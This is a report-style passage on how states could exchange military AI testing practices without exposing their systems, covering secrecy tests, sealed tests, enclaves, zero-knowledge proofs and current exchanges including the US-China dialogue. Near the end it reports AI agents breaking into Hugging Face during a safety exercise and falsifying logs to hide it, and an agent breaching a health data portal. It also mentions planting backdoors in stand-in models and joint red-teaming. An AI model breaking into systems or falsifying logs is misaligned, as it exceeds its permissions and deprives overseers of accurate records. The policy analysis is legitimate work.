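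The army also can't replace this secret as quickly as it could replace a key, because it would have to retrain the model and repeat the field trials.

Guest and Williams propose a similar test for measures that keep dangerous AI from spreading. Under this test, experts should discuss a measure in detail only if knowing the details doesn't make it easier to bypass. Guest and Williams think detailed information about how a developer secures its weights might fail the test. States could still share standards for protecting weights. An army can publish which kind of encryption it uses without revealing where the guards stand or which computers still run old software. The security of real buildings depends on such secrets, though Kerckhoffs might have objected that it shouldn't, and hiding weak points gives the army time to fix them.

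A practice that passes the test will keep protecting its owner after a rival learns it, but the owner may still have reason not to share it, because the rival may use it to shut out the owner's spies or to build a better weapon. The owner would gain little by withholding encryption and file-signing practices, since good standards are already public, but would gain a lot by withholding an unpublished method that greatly improved the drone's detection of hidden tanks.

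### A provisional sorting

The table applies these arguments to the earlier ladder of things to share. It leaves out general commitments and adds some rungs for security and accidents. "Partners only" means states that will rely on the system in battle or that use the same model, and even they should get only what they need. "Withheld" means withheld from other states, though the army's own crews and testers may still need the information.

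The entries are starting points, because an item's sensitivity can change with circumstances. For example, a pass mark becomes less sensitive once the system has left service, and a set of test images becomes more sensitive if one of them was taken secretly inside a rival's hangar.

| Practice or item | Who should get it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test procedures | Public | They can improve anyone's testing, and the Pentagon already publishes many |
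| Rules for test rigour and accident severity | Public | They apply to many systems and don't reveal how any of them performs |
| Rules for reporting and investigating accidents | Public | A rival is more likely to believe an explanation if it knew the rules beforehand |
| General test software, with its source code | Public | Others can inspect it for traps, and it needn't contain military data |
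| Standards for encrypting weights and signing files | Public | Protection depends on the keys, which each state keeps |
| Pass marks for a particular system | Partners only | They help a partner decide when to rely on it, but suggest its targets and tolerated failures |
| Labelled test images | Partners only | A partner can check its own models, but a rival could use them to choose a better detector |
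| Scores by condition, and known weaknesses | Partners only | An ally needs to know when the system fails, and so does an enemy |
| A red team's working attacks on a fielded system | Withheld | An enemy could use them at once, and a fix may take months |
| Weights, signing keys and details of how a site is guarded | Withheld | They would let a thief copy the model, forge an update or get past the defences |

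## How can an exchange be run without exposing the systems behind it?

An army may want a partner to know that its reconnaissance drone passed a demanding test, without revealing the score, the pictures or anything about the model. The partner has little reason to believe an announcement alone, but the evidence it would ask for is usually what the army wants to hide. The simplest ways around this take almost no effort but leave the partner relying on the army's word. The most demanding methods replace some of that trust with mathematics, but in 2026 they are still impractical for the largest models.

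Experts discussed many of the simpler methods at a 2023 workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held on confidence-building measures for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Shoker and colleagues wrote up the participants' list, which included hotlines, incident reports, published descriptions of models, joint red-teaming, table-top exercises and shared test data. They left out cyber risks, which they thought deserved a separate forum. These are proposals, so the list is more useful as a set of options than as evidence that any of them works.

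### Procedures, stand-ins and edited incident reports

An army can publish a procedure by writing down how it tests, removing numbers and system names, and checking the text against what it has already released. This keeps the system's details out of the text, though a rival may notice a missing step. The Pentagon's public manuals show that this can be done. An even less revealing option from the 2023 workshop is to name the officials who must approve a worrying capability, or to define which capabilities need their approval. But outsiders can't check any of this information, and Shoker and colleagues point out that rivals have reasons both to exaggerate and to play down what their models can do.

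The two sides can work on a real civilian system as a stand-in for their military ones. They might take a civilian drone that counts lorries in car parks, or build a detector from public pictures of farm machinery. They test it together, argue about the results, and then apply what they learned to their own systems separately. Neither side shares its military models, data or scores, but each still learns how good the other's testers are and what they ask about.

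One team can also plant a backdoor in a purpose-built stand-in and see whether the other team's tests find it. Allies have already worked together on civilian models. Bucknall and colleagues cite a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model by the American and British AI safety institutes. The main doubt is whether lessons from a civilian setting, such as a car park, apply to a battlefield, where an adversary is trying to fool the camera.

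Partners can learn about real failures from incident reports. Before sharing a report, an army removes the date, place, unit and type of drone, and keeps the task, the error and what might have caught it. An edited report might read: "An aerial detector mistook a farm vehicle for a military one in low sun. The operator had accepted every earlier detection that day and did not check the second camera." Any army that receives this report can test its own drones in low sun and look at how its operators behave after a run of correct detections.

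Even without a name, the report reveals that some state's detector fails in low sun. If only one state in the region flies such drones, readers can tell which state it is. A central office that pooled reports from a dozen armies would hide the source better. The workshop participants compared such an office to the computer emergency response teams that many countries run. They also noted that other industries protect reports with anonymization, trusted third parties, confidentiality agreements and audits.

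They could not settle which model behaviours count as incidents, why a state would join, or how anyone would know the reports were accurate. The public databases they looked at in 2023 relied mainly on journalism. Bucknall and colleagues think a shared definition of an AI incident would at least make national schemes compatible.

A channel for bad news can also go unused. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary. Shoker and colleagues cite a researcher who attributed the refusal to an impulse in the Chinese system to avoid blame for a mistake. Officers in any army who feel the same impulse will write very few incident reports.

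### Joint exercises and red teams

In a table-top exercise, officials talk through an invented crisis, as the American and Chinese experts did with Green-Land and Blue-Land. No real system is involved, so the only information at risk is how the players think, and they can hide some of that by playing a role. But Shoker and colleagues warn that simulations are hard to organise between states that don't trust each other.

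Live exercises are more demanding. NATO's cyber defence centre runs one every year, Locked Shields, in which some teams attack and others defend. More than 2,000 specialists from 32 countries attended in 2022. The workshop participants suggested adding foundation models to Locked Shields, and thought the UN institute UNIDIR could host a red-teaming exercise linked to its members' talks on autonomous weapons.

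If a state let a rival's red team attack its real drone, the rival would learn the drone's weaknesses. The two states' red teams can instead attack the same stand-in and compare results. This protects both states' drones but not the teams' attack methods. A team that uses its best attack shows the other side what to defend against, so both teams will probably hold back, and the results may understate the real threat.

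### A neutral test body

None of these methods lets a partner check a claim about the real drone, but a neutral test body could. The two sides would agree on a test and a pass mark, the army would deliver its model, and the partner would deliver the pictures. The body would run the test on computers with no outside connection, report the result in one line, and delete the model and the pictures.

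An international body could hold both the army's model and the partner's pictures, so that neither side sees the other's material. International inspectors already check compliance with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the idea has some precedent. But a spy who recruits one of the body's technicians gets both the model and the pictures, and a model is easier to steal than a drum of chemicals because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place.

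Two older arrangements suggest ways to limit what the outsider learns. Under the Open Skies Treaty, a country could inspect a foreign aircraft before it flew over the country's territory, or provide its own aircraft for the flight. The army could likewise provide the test computer and let the partner inspect it. In 2000, as part of the American–Russian exchanges on warheads, scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated an "information barrier". Instruments measured the plutonium in a closed container, but the display gave only yes-or-no answers to questions fixed in advance, such as whether the plutonium was weapons-grade. The detailed readings, which would have revealed something about the design, stayed inside the machine. No treaty inspection ever used the device, so the demonstration shows little beyond the fact that the engineering works.

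A neutral body could also have the much smaller job of keeping records. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) discusses public agencies that use AI to judge grant applications. It describes a conflict of interest when the agency that uses a model also keeps the record of which version is approved, and suggests that a regulator, a standards body or a consortium keep that record instead. For rival armies, the body could store just the digital fingerprints of models and tests, so anyone who broke in would find only strings of digits.

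### A sealed test, step by step

Armies can use a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, to protect training data. Anyone with a file can calculate its fingerprint, but nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the file or, in practice, make a different file with the same fingerprint. A state can therefore commit to a file's contents without revealing them.

Suppose two armies agree to test each other's drones. Each collects 300 labelled pictures of vehicles, adds a long random number to the file, and publishes the file's fingerprint. Without the random number, a rival could guess which pictures the file contains and confirm the guess by calculating the fingerprint. Before running any tests, each army also publishes a fingerprint of its drone's AI model, and the two agree on a pass mark of 90%.

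This order prevents either army from swapping in harder pictures after learning what the other's drone does badly, or from retraining its own drone on the pictures it is about to face. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar order for auditing commercial language models: the auditor fixes the measure, the owner commits to the model, and the auditor then chooses the test.

The drone's model gets 290 of the 300 cases right, or 96.7%, but the report gives the score only as "above 90%". The other army therefore knows only that the model got at least 271 right. At 95% confidence, that supports a true success rate of at least about 87% on pictures of this kind, whereas the full score would have supported at least about 94%. The army that owns the drone accepts the weaker claim to keep the exact score and the ten failures secret.

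As with negative guidance, several answers together can reveal nearly everything, even if each one reveals little. If the other army may choose a new pass mark each time, it can halve the range of possible scores with every question.

| Question | Answer | Range left for the score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50%? | Yes | 50 to 100 |
| Above 75%? | Yes | 75 to 100 |
| Above 87.5%? | Yes | 87.5 to 100 |
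| Above 93.75%? | Yes | 93.75 to 100 |
| Above 96.88%? | No | 93.75 to 96.88 |
| Above 95.31%? | Yes | 95.31 to 96.88 |
| Above 96.09%? | Yes | 96.09 to 96.88 |

Each question halves the range of possible scores, so seven questions narrow it from 100 points to 0.78 of a point. In this example, the score must be 289 or 290 out of 300. An army that has already announced a score "above 90%" is more exposed, because four well-chosen questions would locate its score just as closely.

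Letting the other army choose the test pictures is more dangerous than letting it choose the pass mark. Suppose the drone finds 95% of vehicles under 11 kinds of cover and 30% under a twelfth. The other army fills a test with equal numbers of pictures of six kinds. The drone scores about 84% and fails if the twelfth kind is among them, and otherwise scores about 95% and passes. Either result rules out six kinds, so at most four such tests identify the cover the other army should buy to hide its vehicles.

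The two armies therefore have to cap the number of questions and agree beforehand on the share of each test given to each condition. To show that it kept to the agreement, each army can fingerprint each of its pictures separately and afterwards reveal a random 30 of the 300, which exposes only a tenth of the set.

A fingerprint doesn't prove that anyone reported the result honestly. An army that runs the test itself can lie about the result, and letting the other army run it means handing over the model. They therefore need a neutral body to run the test or, if they can't agree on one, special hardware or mathematics.

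### Secure computing environments

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The enclave's memory is encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also holds a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. It uses the key to sign a statement of exactly which software is running, and outsiders can check the signature.

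*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a test designed around such hardware. In the drone case, the two armies would first agree on a test program and read its code. They would then start the enclave and check the signed statement. One army would send its model and the other its pictures, each encrypted so that only the enclave could open it. The program would run the test and output a single overall result, with a signed statement linking that result to the fingerprints of the model, the program and the pictures. This statement would go into a public log.

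Neither army sees the other's file. The test program returns only a single result, because a program designed to steal the model could otherwise hide pieces of it in a long report.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a language model of 8 billion weights, using Amazon's enclaves and 500 questions from each of three public tests. It worked, but the enclave produced fewer than two tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about twice the price on an ordinary processor without an enclave and 48 times the price on the graphics processor. They expect the extra cost to fall to perhaps five times with newer graphics processors that have their own enclaves. For 300 pictures, either cost would be negligible to a defence ministry.

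Trust is a bigger obstacle than cost, because both sides have to trust the company that made the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such chips. The Chinese army is very unlikely to put a drone's model into an American enclave, or the American army to use a Chinese one. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware and letting each party decide which result to believe. That makes a false result more likely to be noticed, but they concede that it also makes a leak more likely, since one broken enclave is enough to expose the model. Allies who already buy each other's chips could use this method much sooner than rivals.

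### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one side show the other that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be "the model with this fingerprint scores above 90% on these pictures". The owner runs the model on its own computers, so neither side has to trust a chip maker or a neutral body.

The underlying idea is that a random check can expose a false calculation. The owner turns the model's arithmetic into polynomials, which are the curves of school algebra. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the checker picks one point at random out of p, a false claim survives with a probability of at most

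d / p

With a degree of a million and 10⁷⁰ possible points, that chance is one in 10⁶⁴. The owner also masks the committed values with random numbers, so the checker learns nothing more about the weights from the answer at the chosen point.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) used proofs of this kind to show that models with secret weights had reached stated scores on public data. Making such a proof is slow. *Certified but Private* (2026) covers a guarantee that would interest any army, namely that no small change to a picture alters the model's answer. For one tiny network that reads handwritten digits, an ordinary program establishes this guarantee in about a ten-thousandth of a second, while proving it without revealing the network takes 23 seconds, about 175,000 times as long.

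For larger models, *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes earlier work on decision trees. Both *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and *DiFR* (2025) give proof times for zkLLM, and *DiFR* adds one for a general-purpose compiler, which can produce proofs for many kinds of model. *ZKTorch* (2025) describes an example of such a compiler. The times are only roughly comparable because the researchers used different hardware and proved different things.

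| Model | What the proof covers | Time to make it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small digit readers | One guarantee against small changes | 23 to 106 seconds | *Certified but Private* |
| Decision tree with 23 levels | Accuracy on 5,000 images | 250 seconds | *VeriLoRA* |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights, with a general-purpose compiler | One token of an answer | 2,646 seconds | *DiFR* |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | One run of the model | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
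| Llama-2, 13 billion weights | One run of the model | 803 seconds | *DiFR* |
| Language models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | One run on 512 tokens | 41 to 59 seconds | Liang and colleagues |
| Language model of 13 billion weights | One run on 512 tokens | 131 seconds | Liang and colleagues |

A language model runs once for every token it writes, so long answers take the longest to prove. At 803 seconds a run, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days. A test of 300 questions with one short answer each would take about 11 hours on one graphics processor, at 131 seconds a question, and the other side could check each proof in under half a second.

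That last estimate is uncertain because Liang and colleagues measured or estimated the parts of the calculation separately, on synthetic inputs, and added them up. Nobody has yet shown that a complete proof would be as fast. Their method also hides only the model. The owner sees the test questions once it has committed, and the auditor can't use them again.

Memory is another limit. In *NanoZK* (2026), a single component of a fairly narrow language model needed more than 128 gigabytes. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) claims that its framework can support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, and that proofs stay the same size however large the model is. But a short proof can take a very long time to make, so this doesn't show that the method is practical at that scale.

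Some methods are faster but reveal more. The lighter protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes milliseconds, but each check discloses some of the model's weights. A company might accept that, but an army probably wouldn't if it expected a rival to request many checks.

*Beyond Training* (2026) rates zero-knowledge proofs as still needing research and development, and found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them as a product. That rating seems fair for the largest language models, but the drone's detector is a better candidate because it is much smaller. If a proof for one picture took two hours, 300 pictures would take 25 days on one machine or one day on 25 machines, which is tolerable for a test that two governments might hold once a year. No source here reports anyone trying such proofs on a military model.

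### What none of these methods can prove

An army could submit an excellent model to the exchange and use a different one in its drones. The fingerprint identifies the model that was tested, but the partner can't check which model a drone at the front is running. Schnabl and colleagues address this problem for chatbots by running the service in an enclave that compares the model's fingerprint with the one in the audit log and does not start if they differ. They suggest that the same method could prove which model was driving a self-driving car when it had an accident. A military drone would need its own secure chip, which an enemy could study after recovering the wreck. The partner would also need signed statements from drones on real missions, which few armies would provide.

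Inspectors could check some drones at a factory, but the army may retrain the detector the following month. An honest army can also accidentally test a different version from the one it uses. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress their model to fit it into the enclave, and it scored 51.4% on one test, compared with 58.9% for the full version. An army should therefore test the compressed version that flies on the drone.

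The test may also be a poor guide to how the drone would perform in war. Even a perfect proof that it got 290 pictures right doesn't show how it would perform with a kind of netting that wasn't in them, a shaking camera or a tired crew. Liang and colleagues caution that their certificate concerns one stated property and doesn't establish a model's safety, origin or fitness for a use. Sealing makes this problem slightly worse, because people who can't see the pictures can't object if they all show dry roads at noon. The armies can reduce the problem by debating the test conditions before anyone seals anything, and they may learn more from that debate than from the result.

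### The order in which to set up an exchange

An official should begin with the purpose of the exchange, because it determines what the partner needs to know. If the aim is to stop border patrols from shooting by mistake, the partner needs to know whether a drone responds to a recall order. The drone's score at finding tanks is irrelevant for that purpose, but it matters a great deal to an ally that will depend on the drone in battle.

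The next step is to write a list of what to protect, which should include combinations of individually harmless facts. American officials did something like this for the exchanges with Chinese nuclear laboratories in the 1990s. They approved the topics in advance and briefed their scientists on how to handle sensitive questions. One Chinese institute turned down a joint seismic experiment because the data might have revealed the size of China's past nuclear tests. A refusal like that is easier to accept if both sides have agreed from the start that either may refuse without giving a reason.

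The official should wait until then to choose a partner and decide which institution will represent it, because state laboratories, companies and universities differ in what they can keep secret and what they can promise. The official should also consider the partner's skill, since a team that can't build a fair test itself will gain little from a sealed test.

The fourth step is choosing a method, and the simplest one that serves the purpose is usually best. Edited incident reports and work on a stand-in system need no special hardware and would probably prevent more accidents between rivals than a cryptographic proof. Enclaves and proofs are worth the trouble when a partner has to believe a particular claim and has good reason to doubt it.

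Before the army releases anything, someone outside the drone programme should review it alongside everything the army has already released. The reviewer should also keep count of the pass-or-fail answers the army has given, including those from other offices, because the partner will be counting them too.

The last item is a rule for stopping, which both sides should write down before the first meeting, while neither has a grievance about the exchange. The rule might end the exchange on a fixed date, after a leak, or when one side keeps asking about a subject on the other's protected list. Both sides should also write down who deletes what. For sealed tests, the limit on answers has to cover the model's whole time in service, because even a limit of three a year would allow a seventh answer in the third year.

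## What do states exchange today, with allies and with rivals?

Today's exchanges between governments are much simpler than a sealed test. Allies rent each other's test ranges, write security advice together and occasionally load each other's models onto their own aircraft. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of dangerous incidents, but have published few details.

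### Renting an ally's test range

In 2021 the United States had bilateral test-and-evaluation agreements with 11 countries: Australia, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Stanley-Lockman explains that these agreements let one country use another's test facilities and pay for each use, without contributing to a common budget. An army whose reconnaissance drone does badly in snow could use such an agreement to test it in a snowy country. A separate programme links the United States with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and in fiscal 2018 the United States began negotiating a similar one with four European countries.

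Partners can also borrow each other's testing tools or run a test together, and the Pentagon can post staff to a foreign facility for a joint project. The postings may be the most valuable of these, because testers can pass on much of what they know only by working side by side, as happened in the American–Russian exchanges on warhead security.

A foreign range can also produce evidence that a home range can't. If developers photographed every tank in the drone's training data near one American base, two weeks of testing in northern Norway would show whether the model has learned to recognise tanks or only that landscape. Stanley-Lockman argues that predictable performance in an unfamiliar place also gives allies a reason to trust a system. The host country's range staff learn about the drone too. If they see it fly every day at noon but never in fog, they can guess a good deal about the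 conditions it can operate in.

Renting a test facility is more practical than building a joint one, which might use better methods but would need two or more governments to agree on a budget. The Pentagon also tests allied products that it may want to buy, and 280 of these tests led to purchases over 40 years. The European Defence Agency keeps a database of test facilities and is responsible for harmonising the more than 100 in Europe.

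None of this was designed for AI, though. Stanley-Lockman called testing an "underrepresented" part of military AI cooperation, and she was proposing ideas for AI, such as working groups that turn ethical principles into tests, rather than describing existing work. The agreements show that allies have the legal and financial means to exchange testing practices, but they are weaker evidence that allies use those means for trained models. Japan and South Korea, which both host American forces, were also not among the 11 countries.

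### NATO's common text

NATO works mainly through documents that all its members accept. In 2023, its review board on data and AI began work on a certification standard to help companies and ministries check whether an AI project follows the alliance's six principles. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 calls for an alliance-wide network for testing and evaluating AI. The network would draw on test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's programme for developing new defence technology.

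A common standard could save a lot of work. If the Dutch and Italian armies accepted the same rules for separating training data from test data, for example, the Dutch could use Italian test results without repeating the trials. They would still have to trust that the Italians had followed the rules, which is easier between allies. They would also have to check that the trials covered the conditions they expect, since test results from Sicily are weak evidence of how a system will perform in Friesland in winter.

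So far, members have mostly shared text through this channel, though a certification standard with real criteria would count as a practice. Individual members would presumably still share scores and weaknesses directly with each other, if at all.

### Swapping models in flight

Australia, Britain and the United States have gone much further under AUKUS, their defence technology partnership. In a joint trial at Upavon in southern England in April 2023, more than 70 people from the three countries operated a mixed group of drones and robotic ground vehicles to find and track real military vehicles. During the flights, the teams retrained their AI models and transferred them between the countries' systems.

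In the deepest form of sharing, a partner receives the system itself. For example, an Australian team might notice that its drone misses a certain armoured vehicle, retrain the model on new pictures and send it to a British drone ten minutes later. The British crew would get a better detector without collecting any pictures. But nobody would have tested the retrained model, and it might make new errors in cases the old one handled well. It might also do worse on the British drone if the two drones' cameras differ.

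The trial showed that the three countries could make the exchange work technically, but not how reliable the exchanged models were. Establishing that would take many more trials than a few days of flying allow. An AUKUS trial in Australia later that year tested security more directly. The partners exposed robotic ground vehicles to electronic attack, lasers and disruption of their navigation signals to see how well the vehicles kept working. In such a trial, partners learn the conditions in which each other's machines fail, information that states normally guard closely.

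In December 2023 the defence ministers of Australia, Britain and the United States announced plans to use common algorithms on maritime patrol aircraft, so that each country could process data from the others' sonar buoys. In 2024 the United States also exempted much of its defence trade with Australia and Britain from export licences. An American engineer who would need a licence to help most foreign armies test a drone may not need one to help the Australian or British army. Some technologies are excluded, but the exemption removes much of the paperwork that used to discourage such help.

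### Advice that rivals can read too

Some allied work is public. In May 2025, American, British, Australian and New Zealand security agencies published joint guidance on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. They wrote it for defence companies, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others.

The guidance covers three dangers: a supplier's data may be untrustworthy, someone may deliberately alter data, and the data a system receives in use may gradually stop resembling its training data. The agencies recommend recording where data came from, using digital signatures and cryptographic hashes to detect changes, encrypting data, restricting access to it and deleting it securely. They also recommend repeating the risk assessment during the system's life.

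A drone team could act on most of this advice right away. For example, it could compute a fingerprint for each training picture, store the list separately, and check the pictures against it before retraining the model. A Chinese or Russian team could do the same, because the guidance is free to download. The four governments evidently accepted this, and most of the methods pass Kerckhoffs's test, meaning they still protect a system when an adversary knows how they work.

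The public guidance recommends controls for data in general but contains nothing about which military datasets someone has tampered with, or how. Any such warnings would have to go through private channels.

### Battlefield data from Ukraine

On 24 August 2026, Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, according to War on the Rocks (2026). Under the agreement, Britain can train its military AI on battlefield data. In return, Ukraine gets support from Britain's AI industry and researchers.

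This data is valuable because it shows equipment as soldiers actually use it. Staged photographs of tanks rarely include burnt trees, improvised armour, mud on the lens or a crew trying to hide. British testers could set aside some of the pictures as a test set and measure how much worse their detectors perform on them than on pictures from a training ground. However, War on the Rocks describes the deal's purpose as training AI models, so it is mainly an exchange of capability. Whether it also improves assurance will depend on whether testers get some of the pictures before developers train on them all.

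The enemy controls part of what any image from the front shows, so British teams would also need the records of who collected and labelled these pictures. Those records could reveal where Ukrainian units were operating, which gives Ukraine a good reason to edit them before sharing them.

On 22 September, Britain announced an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States. Its aims are to help the two forces work together, use AI for defence and protect critical infrastructure. These aims would give Britain good reasons to ask for American test results, but they don't make clear whether Britain will get any.

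According to War on the Rocks, Britain can't demand access to the most advanced American models, so its government testers worryingly depend on trust and goodwill. Some British policymakers also fear a "kill switch" that would let Washington cut off models the armed forces rely on. Pakistan had the same fear about American nuclear locks, but Britain is one of America's closest allies, so good relations evidently don't remove the worry. A contract that guaranteed Britain access for testing, and notice before the supplier changed or withdrew a model, would help more than further general assurances of friendship.

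| Arrangement | What passes | Use for assurance |
|---|---|---|
| American test-and-evaluation agreements | Access to ranges, tools, staff | Evidence from new conditions |
| NATO's AI strategy and review board | Text | Common terms, and possibly common criteria |
| AUKUS trials | Models, data and results | Checks that systems work together, including under attack |
| Data security guidance of May 2025 | Text | Procedures that any team can follow |
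| Avengers AI Labs | Battlefield data | Realistic pictures, if testers get some of them |
| UK–US partnership of September 2026 | Unclear | Depends on the detailed terms |

### Declarations that most states could sign

Outside these alliances, governments mainly exchange commitments. The American-led Political Declaration of 2023 has some of the clearest language on testing. Endorsing states are supposed to test the safety, security and effectiveness of a military AI system for its well-defined uses and throughout its life. If a system keeps learning in service, they should check that it hasn't lost any critical safety feature. They should also add safeguards against failure, such as a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

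For the reconnaissance drone, this means testing it again after retraining and giving the crew a way to stop it. The declaration doesn't specify how many trials are enough, what score to require or who should check. Two governments could therefore follow it in good faith and produce drones of very different quality. In March 2024, the endorsing states set up working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. The assurance group could in principle turn the declaration's sentences about testing into shared procedures.

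By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the American declaration, but China, Russia and India had not. One likely reason China and Russia did not endorse it is that the United States wrote the text and invited others to accept it. *US and China can show world leadership by safeguarding military AI*, a 2023 opinion article in the South China Morning Post, treats the declaration and a 2021 Chinese position paper as valuable but "unilateral", and urges the two governments to develop measures together.

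The REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea started, are an attempt at a more neutral setting. China and the United States both supported the first summit's call to action in 2023, but China didn't endorse the second summit's text in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither China nor the United States was among them. That text encouraged risk assessments, robust testing, operator training and, where national security allows, the sharing of information by states on how they oversee military AI.

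The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Each government would like everyone to be careful but fears being careful alone. The American absence also fits President Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is his administration's preferred name for AI.) But the A Coruña text was not regulation, and the United States, which already publishes its testing manuals, would have given up little by signing. The refusal probably had more to do with diplomacy than with protecting secrets.

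The United Nations has the widest membership of any forum, but exchanges there have so far been the least detailed. In December 2024 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in the military domain by 159 votes to two, with Russia and North Korea against and five states abstaining. Russia has long preferred to keep such discussions in an expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva, where decisions require consensus and any member can block a result. In the resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. A year later it passed a second resolution, which set up the informal talks of June 2026.

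Collecting governments' views has some value as an exchange, because each government has to write down what it thinks and others can compare the answers. But an engineer could not learn how to test a drone from the submissions.

### The United States and China, 2024–2026

Official AI talks between the United States and China began in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. In November that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two governments held no other official AI dialogue for more than two years after the Geneva meeting, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they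 met in Beijing in May 2026.

| Date | Event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | Exchange of views |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet in Peru | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | Agreement to start an AI dialogue |
| September 2026 | First dialogue, then a summit in Washington | Promise of a second dialogue and an incident channel |
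| 2–3 November 2026 | Military working group in Washington | Discussion of more ways to communicate |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Spoken understanding on humans in military decisions |
| 27 November 2026 | Date set for the second dialogue | Unclear |

The new dialogue started as part of the trade negotiations. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the first session in September, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, describes the wider economic consultations in generic terms as "candid, in-depth and constructive".

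A few days later the two presidents met in Washington. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in Erica Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), the two countries would set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next exchange by November, and create "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry used nearly the same words, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

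Trump set a limit straight afterwards, saying he was "not looking to open it up" because the United States was at least a year ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was apparently talking about AI technology in general. His remark leaves room for exchanging test procedures, since these don't require access to anyone's models, but a cautious American official could easily read it as an instruction to share nothing.

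### What the incident channel would have to carry

Two incidents in 2026, both described in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, strengthened the case for such a channel. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. An OpenAI agent also breached a government health data portal in Australia. If similar agents had entered a Chinese military network, Beijing might have had to decide quickly whether the American government had sent them. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it had not ordered such an attack.

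A phone line alone wouldn't be enough, because someone in Washington would have to know about the intrusion before Beijing called, and agents that falsify their logs make it harder to detect. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one side notifies the other, and probably assign technical staff to the job.

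The two sides also need to agree on what an incident is. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks using AI. A government that discovers an intrusion may not know which of these it is, so a sensible rule would let it report the intrusion before classifying it.

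Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, raises the same issues about the plans in more detail in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The article cites people involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations. The practical questions it lists are which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side doesn't report. It also says the two sides should agree on how to grade risks, because they can't coordinate if they disagree about which ones are major.

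These questions are about procedure, so the answers would be real practices that officials could follow, and would reveal little about either side's models. The content of a report is riskier. Telling the other side that an agent left its test environment is fairly harmless, but explaining how it got out could help somebody build an agent that does the same. Triolo thinks the channel could be useful even when relations are tense, but that whether it survives will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

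By mid-November the channel's status was uncertain. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that in a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a direct line for serious incidents as part of his plans for the dialogue but didn't say whether it was working.

### Was testing on the agenda?

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times also quotes him as wanting to exchange practices for keeping human judgment in command. This need not be controversial in Beijing's terms. Gilad Abiri's article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Caixin on 24 November, proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

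But "advanced models before their release" means commercial models such as chatbots and agents. An army that adapts one could benefit indirectly, because a model tested for unauthorised behaviour should be a safer starting point. The practices would help it little in testing the finished military system. For example, companies don't release a reconnaissance drone's detector to the public, and its crew mainly needs to know whether it finds tanks under netting.

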